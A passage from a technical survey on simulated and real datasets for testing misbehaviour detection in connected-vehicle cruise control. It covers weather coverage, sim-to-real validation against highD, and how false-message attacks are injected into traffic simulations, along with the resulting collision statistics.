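None of the five includes snow, which makes up a quarter of RACCON's conditions. Three of SV2V-RSim's four weather types differ from each other only in the sky. SCOPE has no light or moderate rain, because its weakest rain is 10 mm/h, which counts as heavy on BSI's scale.

The scenes also cover little driving time. SimBEV2X records 20 frames a second, so its 102,200 frames amount to 85 minutes. Rendering them took one graphics card 44 days, because up to eight vehicles carried a full set of sensors. Rendering six hours of driving, the length of RACCON's recordings, would have taken the same card about half a year.

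Karvat and Givigi wrote in 2024 that no real cooperative dataset focused on bad weather. *CoInfra* (2025) has since provided one, recorded from eight roadside stations, and *CATS-V2V* (2025) covers vehicle-to-vehicle perception in adverse traffic scenarios. These real recordings test the finished system better than simulation does, but researchers cannot use them to produce a foggy night on demand or to replay the same junction in clear weather.

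### Detection accuracy by condition

For every condition, Karvat and Givigi report the average precision of CoBEVT, a detector that combines camera and lidar data from several vehicles. Average precision rises when the detector finds more of the real cars and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover.

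They ran the detector twice, first after training on OPV2V's clear-weather scenes and again after further training on Adver-City. The figures below are averages of their scores for day and night and for sparse and dense traffic:

| Condition | Trained on clear weather only | Further trained on Adver-City |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 42.6 | 53.6 |
| Soft rain | 39.2 | 55.5 |
| Heavy rain | 38.5 | 55.1 |
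| Fog | 36.8 | 53.9 |
| Fog with heavy rain | 37.0 | 54.8 |

When the detector is trained on clear-weather data, fog lowers its score by about six points and darkness by about three. Glare, which occurs only by day, lowers it from 44.1 to 40.5. Moving to a new dataset has a much larger effect. The same detector scored 70.3 on OPV2V's own test scenes but 46.7 on Adver-City's easiest condition, where the roads were different, the lidar was coarser and the cameras were in other positions.

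After further training, the weather effect disappears, and the detector does slightly worse in clear weather than in rain. CARLA's lidar is the most likely explanation. If rain and fog never affect it, a detector trained in CARLA can learn to rely on the lidar whenever the camera image is poor. On a real road, fog would degrade both sensors at once, so relying on the lidar would fail when it was most needed. A dataset that simulates weather in only one sensor may therefore make a defence seem robust to weather while training it to rely too heavily on the other sensor.

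Chance may also explain part of the pattern. The test set for the second column covers one junction in 22 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and every average in that column comes from 80 seconds of driving. Traffic also moved slightly differently in each scene. Dense traffic lowered the score by nearly ten points compared with sparse traffic, far more than any weather did.

The overlap rule also makes these scores less useful for judging following distance. A predicted box for a 4.5 m car can be 1.5 m too far forward and still count as correct, because it overlaps the true box for 3 m of their combined 6 m length. That error is larger than CACC's minimum gap of 1 m. A tester checking a claimed position against the sensors needs the distance errors in each condition as well as the detection score.

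### How close the scenes are to real ones

Karvat and Givigi used the Fréchet Inception Distance to compare rainy daytime images from Adver-City, their simulated dataset, with those from three real datasets. This measure passes two sets of images through a neural network and compares the resulting features, so identical sets score 0. Adver-City scored 147 against BDD100K, an American dataset, and 145 against nuScenes, from the United States and Singapore, while the two real datasets scored 96 against each other. The Canadian dataset Boreas was further from BDD100K, at 190, because it has raindrops on the camera lens. The measure therefore reflects camera conditions as much as the realism of the rain. Rain also changed the simulated images less than the real ones, with a distance between rainy and clear images of 61 for Adver-City and 73 to 185 for the real datasets.

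Performance on real data is a more useful test. Wu and colleagues trained two detectors on different datasets and tested them on V2XReal, a real cooperative dataset. The table gives average precision for cars, from lidar, with the same overlap rule:

| Training data | Where2comm | CoBEVT |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, OPV2V | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Simulated, SV2V-RSim | 27.2 | 34.3 |
| Real, V2XReal | 51.1 | 53.6 |
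| SV2V-RSim and real data, then real data | 52.2 | 54.3 |

Better rendering narrowed the sim-to-real gap considerably, but a detector trained only on simulated scenes still scored only 53 to 64% as high as one trained on real data. Adding simulated scenes to real ones raised the score by about one point. Wu and colleagues did not break these results down by weather, and because the test used lidar, it shows little about whether simulated camera images of rain or darkness are realistic.

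### Telling an attack from a blinded sensor

When a message and a sensor disagree, either may be wrong. SPADE, a simulated dataset from September 2026, contains false traffic-signal messages and tests whether a defence can tell deliberate attacks from cases where the environment has degraded the sensors.

Traffic signals are a hard case because lidar can find the housing but only a camera can tell red from green. Glare or fog can therefore remove the only independent evidence of the colour. Simulators suit this task well because the signal's true state is known. Mehr and colleagues' tool, for example, records the current colour and timing of each traffic light near a vehicle.

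A camera's failure to confirm a signal message is strong evidence that the message is false in clear daylight, but almost no evidence in dense fog. Suppose 1% of messages are false and the camera never confirms a false one, but fails to confirm an honest one 2% of the time in clear daylight and 30% of the time in dense fog. When the camera fails to confirm a message, the chance that the message is false is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 34% in clear daylight and 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30) = 3% in fog.

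Whether fog or an attack is the cause may hardly matter to the driver at first, because slowing down is the right response to an unconfirmed green light in both cases. The cause matters when the car decides whether to report misbehaviour. Reporting every disagreement could lead the credential system to revoke a legitimate roadside unit on a foggy morning, but if the car attributes every disagreement in fog to the weather, an attacker can avoid being reported by waiting for fog.

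A dataset for this task needs a similar proportion of attacks in every condition. If the attacks occur mostly in clear weather, a learned defence can score well by recognising the weather and ignoring the message. CARLA's simulated weather also degrades camera images without affecting lidar. A defence trained there could learn that bad weather never affects lidar, and then mistake real fog, which degrades both sensors, for an attack.

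### Changing the weather in a recorded drive

Generative video models offer a way around hand-built weather. They learn from large amounts of video what rain, snow and night look like, then redraw an existing drive in the new condition. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer, released in 2025, works in this way:

1. Software extracts the structure of the recorded video, such as edges, the distance to each point, or the outline of each object.
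2. The user describes the new condition in words, for example a snowy road at night.
3. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by both the description and the extracted structure.
4. The user attaches the original labels to the new video.

This method can produce the snow that CARLA lacks, along with details such as slush and wet reflections. The last step is the weak point, because the labels are correct only if the model has left every object where it was. It may drop a distant cyclist, add a parked car, or change a traffic light from red to green.

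Small distortions matter more for checking messages than for training a detector. In an image 1,600 pixels wide with an 80-degree field of view, a 1.5 m tall car 50 m away is about 29 pixels high. If the model redraws it 26 pixels high, software that estimates distance from size places it 55 m away. The car's correct status message then appears to be wrong by 5 m, and the defence either learns to accept errors of that size or raises a false alarm.

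A tester can run a detector on the original and the new video and discard clips where the detected objects have moved or vanished. But detectors also miss objects in realistic fog, so strict filtering removes the hardest scenes. Checking a sample by hand is slower but avoids this bias. Starting from a simulated drive also helps, because the simulator supplies exact distances and outlines to guide the redrawing. Mehr and colleagues plan to make their simulated data realistic, including the views from several vehicles. This is harder than redrawing a single video because each car has to look consistent across all the views.

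NVIDIA researchers reported in 2025 that adding generated driving video to the training data improved lane and object detection. This supports using such video to train the perception part of a defence. It is weaker support for using the video to test whether a vehicle's sensors agree with the messages it receives, because that test needs each scene to be accurate, while a detector can benefit from thousands of roughly correct scenes.

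Redrawing the images also leaves the driving unchanged. A video of a dry afternoon redrawn as a snowstorm still shows cars at dry-road speeds and distances, and the recorded status messages still report dry-road braking. Researchers can use such a video to test whether a camera recognises the leading vehicle in snow, but a normal-behaviour model trained on it would treat dry-road driving as normal in snow. To make both the images and the driving realistic, a researcher would have to start with driving recorded or simulated in snow and change only the images.

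## Checking the simulated driving against real driving

People may drive differently in a simulator than on the road, and the drivers in a traffic model follow formulas. A designer therefore has to compare simulated driving with real driving before training a defence on the simulated data. For RACCON, Boddupalli and colleagues used highD, a public dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drone on German motorways.

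### The check on RACCON's data

Boddupalli and colleagues picked four vehicles from highD and plotted the acceleration of each over about 15 seconds, next to a stretch of similar length from the driving simulator. They concluded that the simulated patterns correlate closely with the real ones. They report no correlation coefficient in the text and do not explain how they chose the simulated stretches.

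For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) flew a drone beside motorways at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. The camera covered about 420 m of road, so a typical vehicle stayed in view for only 13.6 seconds. They filmed 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours, always in sunny, windless weather between 8 AM and 5 PM, which kept the pictures sharp and steady.

Only one of RACCON's 24 conditions, daytime highway driving in clear weather, matches these recordings. The comparison therefore does not show how realistically the students drove in snow, at night or in a city.

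Even in that one condition, the simulated and real driving match only loosely. *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) reports that only two of the six sites had a speed limit and that the fastest vehicle reached 246 km/h, whereas the students in RECAP had to obey speed limits. Trucks make up 23% of the vehicles, more than at most nearby counting stations. Most of the videos were recorded between 8:30 AM and 1 PM, so they contain little of the afternoon rush hour. A single site accounts for 78% of the vehicles, according to the counts in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (Arockiasamy and Vinel, 2026).

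### Why similar-looking curves are weak evidence

Motorway driving is mostly uneventful. The distribution that Kruber and colleagues fitted to accelerations in the highD dataset has a standard deviation of about 0.27 m/s², and about 30% of the vehicles never slow down while in view. Curves from simulated and real motorway driving can therefore look alike simply because both are nearly flat.

Simulated and real driving can also match well by chance. A correlation coefficient is 1 when two curves rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. Acceleration changes gradually, so 15 seconds contain few independent values. If there are five, one for every three seconds, two unrelated curves would have a correlation above 0.8 about one time in 20. A 15-minute drive contains 60 separate stretches of 15 seconds, so about three of them would match any given highD vehicle that well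 by chance.

Correlation also doesn't measure differences in size. If the students had braked exactly twice as hard as real drivers, the correlation would still be 1, but a model trained on that data would be badly wrong.

Krajewski and colleagues smoothed highD's trajectories with a model that assumes constant acceleration. This processing may account for some of the resemblance between a smooth simulated curve and a smooth real one.

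### A stronger procedure

A more convincing comparison has five steps:

1. **Match the situation.** Choose real recordings with the same type of road, speed limit, traffic density and kind of vehicle. Density matters because highD's drivers follow more closely as traffic gets heavier (the correlation between traffic flow and the average shortest headway is −0.94). Then process both datasets in the same way, by reducing the simulator's 100 samples a second to highD's 25, cutting the drives into pieces of about 14 seconds and applying the same smoothing. Look for peculiarities of the site, too. The vehicles in highD speed up by 0.12 m/s² on average, possibly because some sites lie just after a ramp, so an accurate simulation of an ordinary stretch of motorway would seem to be wrong by that amount.

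2. **Compare the distributions of speed, acceleration, jerk and headway.** Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Averages are not enough, because highD's speeds cluster around 90 km/h and 120 km/h. A simulation in which everyone drives at about 105 km/h could have nearly the right average with the wrong traffic. Jerk is the hardest of the four to compare, since smoothing flattens sudden changes and highD therefore probably understates it.

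3. **Compare how the values change over time.** If someone shuffled all the samples of a drive, the distributions of speed and acceleration would stay the same, but no car could move that way. One test is to correlate each acceleration with the acceleration one second later. Another is to compare how long braking lasts. With only 14 seconds per vehicle, highD cannot show slower patterns, such as a driver repeatedly stopping and starting in a jam.

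4. **Compare the leading and following vehicles.** A useful quantity is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 30 m that closes at 5 m/s gives 6 seconds. Earlier research found that drivers typically start braking at about that point. However, of 1,785 highD vehicles in this situation, Kruber and colleagues found that only 36% were slowing down at all and 3.8% were braking harder than 1.5 m/s². A simulated driver who always brakes at 6 seconds would be too cautious.

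5. **Repeat the comparison for each condition.** Pooled results can look good while the snow data are poor. With 24 conditions and four quantities there are 96 comparisons, so at the usual 5% significance level about five would fail by chance even if the simulation were perfect.

For RACCON, the fourth step applies to the student and any car ahead. The right comparison for the calculated following vehicle is a real car with CACC, like the two in Nowakowski and colleagues' trial.

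Where nobody has recorded trajectories, researchers can still roughly check simulated driving against measured averages. For example, FHWA reports that heavy snow slows drivers by 5 to 40%, so a simulated slowdown of 2% would be too small.

### A distance between two distributions

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, gives the difference between two distributions as a single number. With equally many values on each side, the calculation is simple. Sort both lists, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on up to the largest, and average the differences. Here are five real and five simulated accelerations in m/s²:

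| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Simulated | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The two averages are equal, but the distance is 0.24 m/s² because the simulated drivers accelerate and brake harder. The distance has the same unit as the data, so a designer can compare it with the alarm threshold.

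Real drivers also differ from each other, which gives a scale for judging the result. The curves that Kruber and colleagues fitted to highD's cars and trucks are about 0.14 m/s² apart. The average acceleration in one Monday morning's recordings at a single site is at least 0.15 m/s² higher than in the whole dataset, so the two differ by at least that much. A simulation 0.24 m/s² from comparable real traffic would therefore be clearly off, while one 0.1 m/s² away might differ no more than one motorway does from another.

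Standard significance tests are less helpful here. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 90,000 samples on each side, even a gap of 0.64 percentage points is statistically significant, so nearly any simulation would fail. The test also assumes independent samples, but successive readings from one drive are not independent. Researchers can instead estimate the uncertainty in the distance by recalculating it many times from randomly drawn whole drives.

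### Hard braking

A simulation can match the averages, and even the whole distribution, and still be wrong about rare events. Hard braking is the most important of these, because a normal-behaviour model that has seldom met it may mistake it for an attack. Kruber and colleagues' counts show how rare it is in 447 hours of driving by 110,381 vehicles:

| Braking harder than | Vehicles | Average driving time per vehicle that did so |
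|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | about 2,980 | 9 minutes |
| 1.5 m/s² | about 990 | 27 minutes |
| 4.0 m/s² | 15 | 30 hours |
| 5.0 m/s² | 5 | 89 hours |

Suppose a defence raises a false alarm whenever the leading vehicle brakes harder than 1.5 m/s², and that such braking lasts two seconds. If leading vehicles braked as they do in highD, false alarms would affect only 0.12% of samples, but the following driver would lose the benefit of the radio about twice an hour, each time when early warning is most valuable.

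The Wasserstein distance is not very sensitive to such events. If a simulation left out all this braking but was otherwise perfect, the distance would be only about 0.0025 m/s². A designer therefore has to compare the tails separately, for instance by counting how many times per hour drivers exceed each level of braking.

RACCON's recordings are too short to compare rates of hard braking with highD's. The one condition that highD matches has only 15 minutes of driving, so even braking above 1.5 m/s² might not occur. Even if all six hours contained no braking above 4 m/s², the true rate could still be as high as one event every two hours, 15 times highD's rate. Observing three such events at highD's rate would take about 90 hours of ordinary driving. Staged emergencies are more practical, provided the designer labels them and does not count them as ordinary driving when estimating alarm rates.

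Extreme values in the real data need care too. The hardest braking in highD was 6.3 m/s², above the 5 m/s² maximum assumed in RACCON's controller. Measurement errors are also concentrated among the extreme values. Krajewski and colleagues report that the original version of NGSIM, an older American trajectory dataset, contains false collisions and physically impossible accelerations. A simulation that matched NGSIM's raw extremes would therefore reproduce camera errors.

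### The tests for MINT-V2X

Few makers of simulated datasets publish a list of checks with pass marks. Anjum, Rezaei and Sookhak (2026), in *MINT-V2X*, did so for three hours of simulated traffic in Corpus Christi, Texas. They combined SUMO with the network simulator OMNeT++ and recorded 1,386 vehicles ten times a second, along with the quality of each vehicle's radio connection. They describe 14 tests and list 15 results, all of them passes. These are some of them:

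| Quantity | Measured | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, average ± standard deviation | 13.85 ± 8.56 m/s | 0 to 25 m/s |
| Acceleration, average ± standard deviation | 0.02 ± 2.60 m/s² | −3 to +3 m/s² |
| Jerk, average and 95th percentile | 6.15 and 16.97 m/s³ | below 10 and below 20 |
| Sudden jumps in position | 0 | 0 |
| Share of messages delivered, average | 28.6% | 8 to 99%, depending on signal quality |
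| Correlation of signal quality with delivery | 0.946 | above 0.8 |
| Message delay, 95th percentile | 22 ms | below 100 ms |

This is good practice because the pass marks are public, most refer to a standard or a known theory, and the SUMO files are available, so others can rerun the traffic simulations and dispute the results. Anjum and colleagues also state clearly that the tests check internal consistency and do not replace field measurements.

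Some of the ranges are too wide to catch unrealistic driving. The simulated accelerations have a standard deviation of 2.60 m/s², nearly nine times that of highD's cars. City traffic stops and starts more than motorway traffic, but 2.60 m/s² is also the maximum acceleration of a default SUMO car. The average jerk is suspicious too, because it means a vehicle's acceleration typically changes by 0.6 m/s² within a tenth of a second. SUMO's default random term could account for much of this, since redrawing it every 0.1 s would alone produce a jerk of about 4.3 m/s³. None of the tests covers headway or how one vehicle responds to another.

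Anjum and colleagues discuss two departures from expected behaviour in the radio data separately from the checks the data passed. One is that the received signal reaches −24.6 dBm, almost 90 times stronger than the −44 dBm upper end of the mobile-network standard's nominal range. They attribute this to transmitters and receivers being less than 100 m apart, where strong signals are plausible.

The second departure is in how quickly the signal weakens with distance. Received power is inversely proportional to distance raised to an exponent. In MINT-V2X the exponent is 1.99, almost exactly the value for empty space, whereas streets lined with tall buildings typically have exponents of 2.7 to 3.0. The simulation has no buildings that block signals. A defence trained on this data to check a sender's claimed position against signal strength would learn the wrong relationship. If the real exponent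 is 3 and the defence assumes 2, with equal loss over the first metre, a car 20 m away would seem to be 89 m away.

The tests also miss a problem with the number of vehicles. Anjum and colleagues report that vehicles enter at an average rate of 1.1 per second, which would give almost 12,000 vehicles over three hours instead of 1,386. The number of records implies that on average only about 91 vehicles were present at once, spread over 61 km². Traffic that sparse offers few examples of vehicles following each other closely.

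### Replaying real traffic with simulated messages

Arockiasamy and Vinel started with real trajectories and simulated only the radio. They converted highD and inD, a related drone dataset of four German city junctions, into SUMO routes and treated every vehicle as connected. For each site, they checked that no vehicle had been lost and compared the average time vehicles took to cross the scene in the recordings and in the simulation. The average difference was 0.3 to 1.2 seconds on the motorways and up to 4.2 seconds at the junctions, where small deviations in stopping and starting add up.

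A difference of 1.2 seconds is large when a vehicle is in view for only 14 seconds. The check also averages positive and negative differences, which can cancel out, so the average of −0.06 seconds at one junction could hide some vehicles that were much too fast and others that were much too slow. The replayed traffic has real vehicles in realistic numbers, but SUMO still determines the details of how they brake and accelerate.

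The replay helps to check the timing of messages. Under the European standard, a car sends a new status message when it has moved 4 m, changed speed by 0.5 m/s or turned by 4 degrees, or after a second if none of these happens. The replayed vehicles sent one every 0.17 to 0.19 seconds on motorways and every 0.29 to 0.41 seconds at junctions. The junction figures agree reasonably well with those from real cars in the Italian city of Modena, which averaged about 0.4 seconds between received messages (Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues, 2026, in *CAMASA*). Datasets with a fixed rate of one or ten messages a second do not have this variation in timing.

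Arockiasamy and Vinel also found that the radio channel was rarely busy, occupied at most about 8% of the time in the busiest highD recording, which had around 78 vehicles. In MINT-V2X, the channel was busy more than 30% of the time in about a quarter of the samples, with far fewer vehicles per square kilometre. The two simulations use different radio technologies and message rates, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the contrast is consistent with Arockiasamy and Vinel's conclusion that synthetic traffic may overstate congestion, which would make lost messages look more normal than they are.

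### The real data available for the check

Simulated driving can be checked against real messages as well as real trajectories. For *V2AIX*, Kueppers, Busch and colleagues (2024) recorded 263,467 status messages from ordinary traffic in January 2024, mostly in the area between Aachen, Cologne and Düsseldorf. Iandolo and colleagues collected more than 40 million in Modena, using 18 roadside receivers. Two smaller collections come from test vehicles, one on the M0 motorway around Budapest and one in Bristol. *A Dataset of Full-Stack ITS-G5 DSRC Communications over Licensed and Unlicensed Bands* (2019) documents the Bristol collection. The US Department of Transportation's ITS DataHub also holds messages from American field tests.

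| Dataset | Type | Roads | Weather and hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | trajectories | motorway | sunny, no wind, 8 AM to 5 PM |
| inD | trajectories | city junctions | daytime and calm weather, since a drone filmed it |
| V2AIX | messages | city, suburb, country, motorway | sunny to cloudy, day, sunrise and sunset |
| CAMASA (Modena) | messages | city | several months, no breakdown |
| Budapest | messages | motorway | one clear day, dry road |
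| Bristol | messages | test route in the city | morning and afternoon |

The V2AIX entry relies on AIthena's *V2AIX* (2025), a data card from a European research project. The card lists no rain, snow or night among the recorded conditions. Together, the documented recordings cover at most three of RACCON's 24 conditions, namely clear days on highways, in suburbs and in cities. The suburban recordings contain only messages.

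Recordings of slow motorway traffic are also scarce. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) used highD to derive tests for a lane-keeping system that works at up to 60 km/h, but notes that a dataset with lower speeds would have been more suitable. Only 2.3% of vehicles in highD averaged 60 km/h or less. In NGSIM, by contrast, traffic is dense and no vehicle averaged more than 75 km/h. The two datasets could complement each other, but they come from different countries and were filmed more than a decade apart.

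Messages are a poor guide to following distance because only connected cars send them. In Modena these are mainly Volkswagens, so the car directly ahead is usually missing from the data. V2AIX includes camera and lidar recordings that could show the car ahead, but only for 1.64 of its 30 hours of messages. None of these datasets was designed mainly to record cars driving with CACC, so they cannot validate RACCON's calculated following vehicle.

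The processed version of the Modena data also needs caution because it has two problems that the raw files avoid. First, Iandolo and colleagues filled the gaps between messages with straight lines to get ten records a second. Messages are 0.4 seconds apart on average, so about three in four records are interpolated. Speed therefore changes at a constant rate between messages, and that rate jumps at each message, so any jerk computed from these records is an artefact. Second, when a car changed its temporary identity, they joined its trips only if it had moved no more than 21 m in 1.5 seconds (50 km/h), so faster cars are more likely to appear as several short trips.

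Modena may still be the best public source for studying city driving in different weather and in darkness. Its sample records carry a date, time and position, so a researcher could look up the weather and daylight and compare speeds in rain with speeds on dry days. For radio reception, *Berlin V2X* (2022) already includes weather information for measurements in the city and on motorways, though from only a few vehicles. PASMO, a Portuguese radar dataset that Iandolo and colleagues describe, links two years of traffic to the weather, but only in ten-minute summaries, so researchers can use it to compare average speeds but not braking.

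Large studies of everyday driving probably include recordings of the missing conditions. In the American SHRP 2 study, 3,150 volunteers drove their own cars between 2010 and 2012, fitted with cameras and a forward radar that measures the gap to the car ahead. The European euroFOT project collected more than 35 million km of driving from about 1,200 drivers. Driving on that scale must include plenty of rain and darkness. Krajewski and colleagues note that neither dataset is freely available, so a designer would need to obtain access before using them to check a simulated night or snowstorm.

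## Adding attacks and faults to the data

Simulated driving data contains no attacks, even when it matches real driving. A tester has to insert false messages, remove real ones, and add harmless faults that a defence might mistake for attacks.

### Sorting attacks by what reaches the car

An attacker can falsify a leading vehicle's acceleration by tampering with its radio, intercepting messages on the way or planting malware in the following vehicle. New techniques keep appearing, so no list of them is complete. Boddupalli and colleagues therefore describe an attack by what it does to the messages, how often it does so and how it affects the following vehicle, rather than by the technique used.

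An attacker who controls only the messages can alter a genuine one, invent a new one or block one. They can do this to single messages, to clusters with genuine messages in between, or continuously. This can raise the risk of collision, lengthen the gaps between vehicles and so waste road space, or make traffic unstable, with gaps that keep growing and shrinking. Jamming the radio channel and diverting messages to the wrong place can be tested the same way, because in both cases the messages don't arrive.

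Three operations, three frequencies and three effects give 27 combinations, or 648 runs across RACCON's 24 conditions. At 30 seconds each, the length Boddupalli and colleagues use for RECAP, the runs total only 5.4 hours of simulated driving.

Boddupalli and colleagues' scheme covers every kind of attack on the messages, which keeps testers from overlooking a whole category. They conclude from this that RACCON withstands any such attack, known or unknown, but the scheme doesn't prove that the defence works throughout each category. The combination "altered, continuous, collision risk", for example, includes errors of every size and shape, and a test samples only a few of them.

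The effect depends on the controller as well as the attack, so a tester has to measure it. The scheme's table of well-known attacks lists jamming as able to waste road space or destabilise traffic, but not to cause collisions. But in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017) caused crashes in a simulated column of eight cars by jamming it. Their attack worked best if it began while the leading car was accelerating, probably because the cars behind kept using the last values they had received.

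In tests of three controllers, false positions caused crashes only with the one that uses transmitted positions. False accelerations of 10 or 30 m/s² hardly affected that controller but made the other two fail almost completely. Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact Sensitivity Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Against Resource-Limited Adversaries* that even two implementations of the same controller can differ considerably. Results for one manufacturer's CACC car therefore don't necessarily apply to another's.

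### Constant, growing, oscillating and random errors

To create a false message, Boddupalli and colleagues add an error to the leading vehicle's true acceleration in one of four ways:

- A constant error stays the same throughout the attack.
- A growing error increases in proportion to time, so it starts out too small to notice.
- An oscillating error follows a sine wave and alternately overstates and understates the acceleration.
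- A random error changes unpredictably, much like sensor noise.

A positive error makes the following vehicle accelerate too much and get too close, while a negative one makes it fall back. One sentence of the RACCON paper reverses these effects, but the next sentence and the CACC formula match the description here.

For RECAP, Boddupalli and colleagues extend the scheme to false speeds and positions. They combine three error shapes (leaving out the random one), two signs and two frequencies into 12 categories. Each category has six versions, for the three inputs singly and in pairs, which makes 72 attacks. They keep the errors small enough that the false values remain physically plausible, because a simple limit would catch a reported acceleration of 50 m/s².

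van der Heijden and colleagues chose extreme values for the opposite reason. They wanted an upper limit on the possible harm, and acknowledge that plausibility checks would detect most of their attacks fairly easily. A test set needs both kinds, since large errors show what is at stake and small ones show whether a detector is any good.

### A check with the CACC formula

Before trusting an attack simulation, a tester can work out one simple case by hand. Suppose the leading vehicle drives at a constant speed but reports an acceleration of e instead of zero. Once the following vehicle has settled at the same speed, its own acceleration is zero, and the CACC formula reduces to

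0 = Ka · e + Kg · (g − v · T − G)

The gap is smaller than normal by (Ka/Kg) · e. With RACCON's constants, an acceleration error e of 0.25 m/s² narrows the gap by 0.66/4.08 × 0.25 = 0.04 m. If the car responds with the 0.4 s lag that Amoozadeh and colleagues assume, the gap overshoots this change by about a fifth before settling.

At 20 m/s, the normal gap is 12 m, which is a headway of 0.6 s. For the headway to fall below 0.55 s, the gap has to shrink by a full metre. By the formula, that takes a constant error of about 6.2 m/s², more than the hardest braking the controller allows for. The results that Boddupalli and colleagues report for a CACC car with no defence are very different:

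| Error added (m/s²) | Frequency | Time with headway below 0.55 s | Collision | Shift of the gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, +0.1 | continuous | 63% | no entry | 2 cm |
| Constant, +0.8 | clustered | 74% | yes | 13 cm |
| Constant, +2.0 | single messages | 0% | no | almost none |
| Oscillating, 0.5 sin(0.02t) | continuous | 33% | yes | about 10 cm at most |
| Random, −2 to +2 | continuous | 0% | no | almost none |

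The same mismatch occurs with negative errors. A clustered error of −0.8 m/s² raised the longest headway to 1.54 s. At 20 m/s, the gap would be almost 19 m longer than normal, whereas the formula gives an increase of 13 cm.

The collisions are also surprising because the controller has an emergency rule that should stop a car creeping closer. When both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and have equally good brakes, the controller brakes fully if the gap falls below 3 m.

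One possible explanation is that the simulated car barely corrected its gap. If the formula's gap term were missing, a constant error of 0.8 m/s² would make the following car close in at 0.66 × 0.8/0.99 = 0.53 m/s. The 12 m gap would shrink by more than 10 m in 20 seconds, while random errors would still cancel out. This resembles the reported pattern, but Boddupalli and colleagues describe no such change to the formula.

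Their description omits several details that could settle the matter, including the response lag, the speed of the leading vehicle, and when each attack began and how long it lasted. It also gives no unit for the time t. For RECAP, the group counts attack times in samples, at 100 per second. If t is in seconds, 0.5 sin(0.02t) takes over five minutes to complete a cycle, so the error would reach only 0.19 m/s² in a 20-second attack. If t counts samples, a cycle takes about three seconds. The unit matters even more for their growing error of 0.3t, which after 20 seconds reaches 6 m/s² if t is in seconds and 600 m/s² if t counts samples.

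Because of this mismatch, the comparison may exaggerate RACCON's benefit. RACCON kept the headway between 0.55 and 0.75 s in all these attacks, but the undefended car in the software may be more vulnerable to attack than its formula implies. Publishing one run with a steady leading vehicle and a constant error would let readers check the simulation against the 4 cm.

### Editing saved logs or attacking a running simulation

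Testers can add false messages after a simulation has finished or while it is running. For VeReMi NextGen, Hermann and colleagues ran the Ingolstadt traffic once, saved every received message and then wrote the attacks into the saved logs. This lets testers add a new attack without running another compute-heavy simulation, and every receiver gets a consistent version of the attack. All 15 attack types also use the same underlying traffic, so differences in traffic can't explain why a detector does better on one type than another.

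Vehicles can't react to attacks that are added to a log. This method is also awkward for attacks that overload the radio channel, because adding thousands of messages doesn't delay or destroy the legitimate ones, as real flooding might, unless the tester models that too.

RACCON's test setup lies between the two methods, because only the calculated following vehicle reacts to the false values. The setup shows how the gap changes, but not how a third car behind would react.

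*CARdea* (Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether reported positions, speeds and accelerations agree. The researchers attacked a running simulation so that false data could affect the receiving car's control system, and the cars around it, over time. They simulated 108 hours of traffic with more than 49,000 vehicles. Attackers appeared with a probability of 5% and sent runs of 30 to 70 false messages, which last three to seven seconds at ten messages a second.

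### What happened when vehicles reacted

The most detailed closed-loop test is the November 2026 study by Gaber and colleagues, built on VaN3Twin. They wrote 76 attack profiles and sorted them into nine suites, such as false speeds, false vehicle dimensions and invented vehicles. They ran their hour of traffic, with 1,870 vehicles, eleven times: once without attacks, once with each suite and once with all suites together. In each attack run, 374 of the vehicles were attackers.

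All 150 vehicles that could react were honest. Each ran three applications, which followed the car ahead, responded to emergency braking warnings and avoided collisions at junctions. If several applications issued a new speed at once, the order of priority was braking warnings, junction warnings, then car following.

In one run, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind it had been moving at 0.57 m/s. That car's car-following application requested 18 m/s, and about two seconds later the car hit the stationary vehicle at 6.6 m/s. The records show each step leading to the crash, from the false message to the application's decision to the car's movement.

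Another sequence shows why attacks have to be added while the simulation is running. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 m/s², and car A began to move in response. A's next message accurately described this movement. Car B received that message and also accelerated from rest, less than a second after the attacker's message. Even a perfect check of B's incoming messages would have found nothing wrong, because B was reacting to an accurate message. Adding the false message to a log afterwards can't reproduce this sequence, because A would not have moved in the recorded run.

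The table shows the collisions in each run. "Linked to an attack" means that at least one car was following a speed command based on a false message when the cars collided.

| Attack suite | Collisions | Linked to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Speed | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Heading and rate of turn | 75 | 0 |
| Position | 74 | 1 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 66 | 0 |
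| All suites together | 66 | 7 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Replayed messages | 61 | 0 |
| Attacks on specific safety applications | 60 | 1 |

Only the speed suite clearly increased collisions. If collisions are independent, its increase of 39 is about three standard deviations (√(105 + 66) ≈ 13). The other changes, from −6 to +10, are all less than one standard deviation. The combined run had no increase, probably because it spread its attackers over all 76 profiles, leaving about five per profile, compared with about 53 in the speed run.

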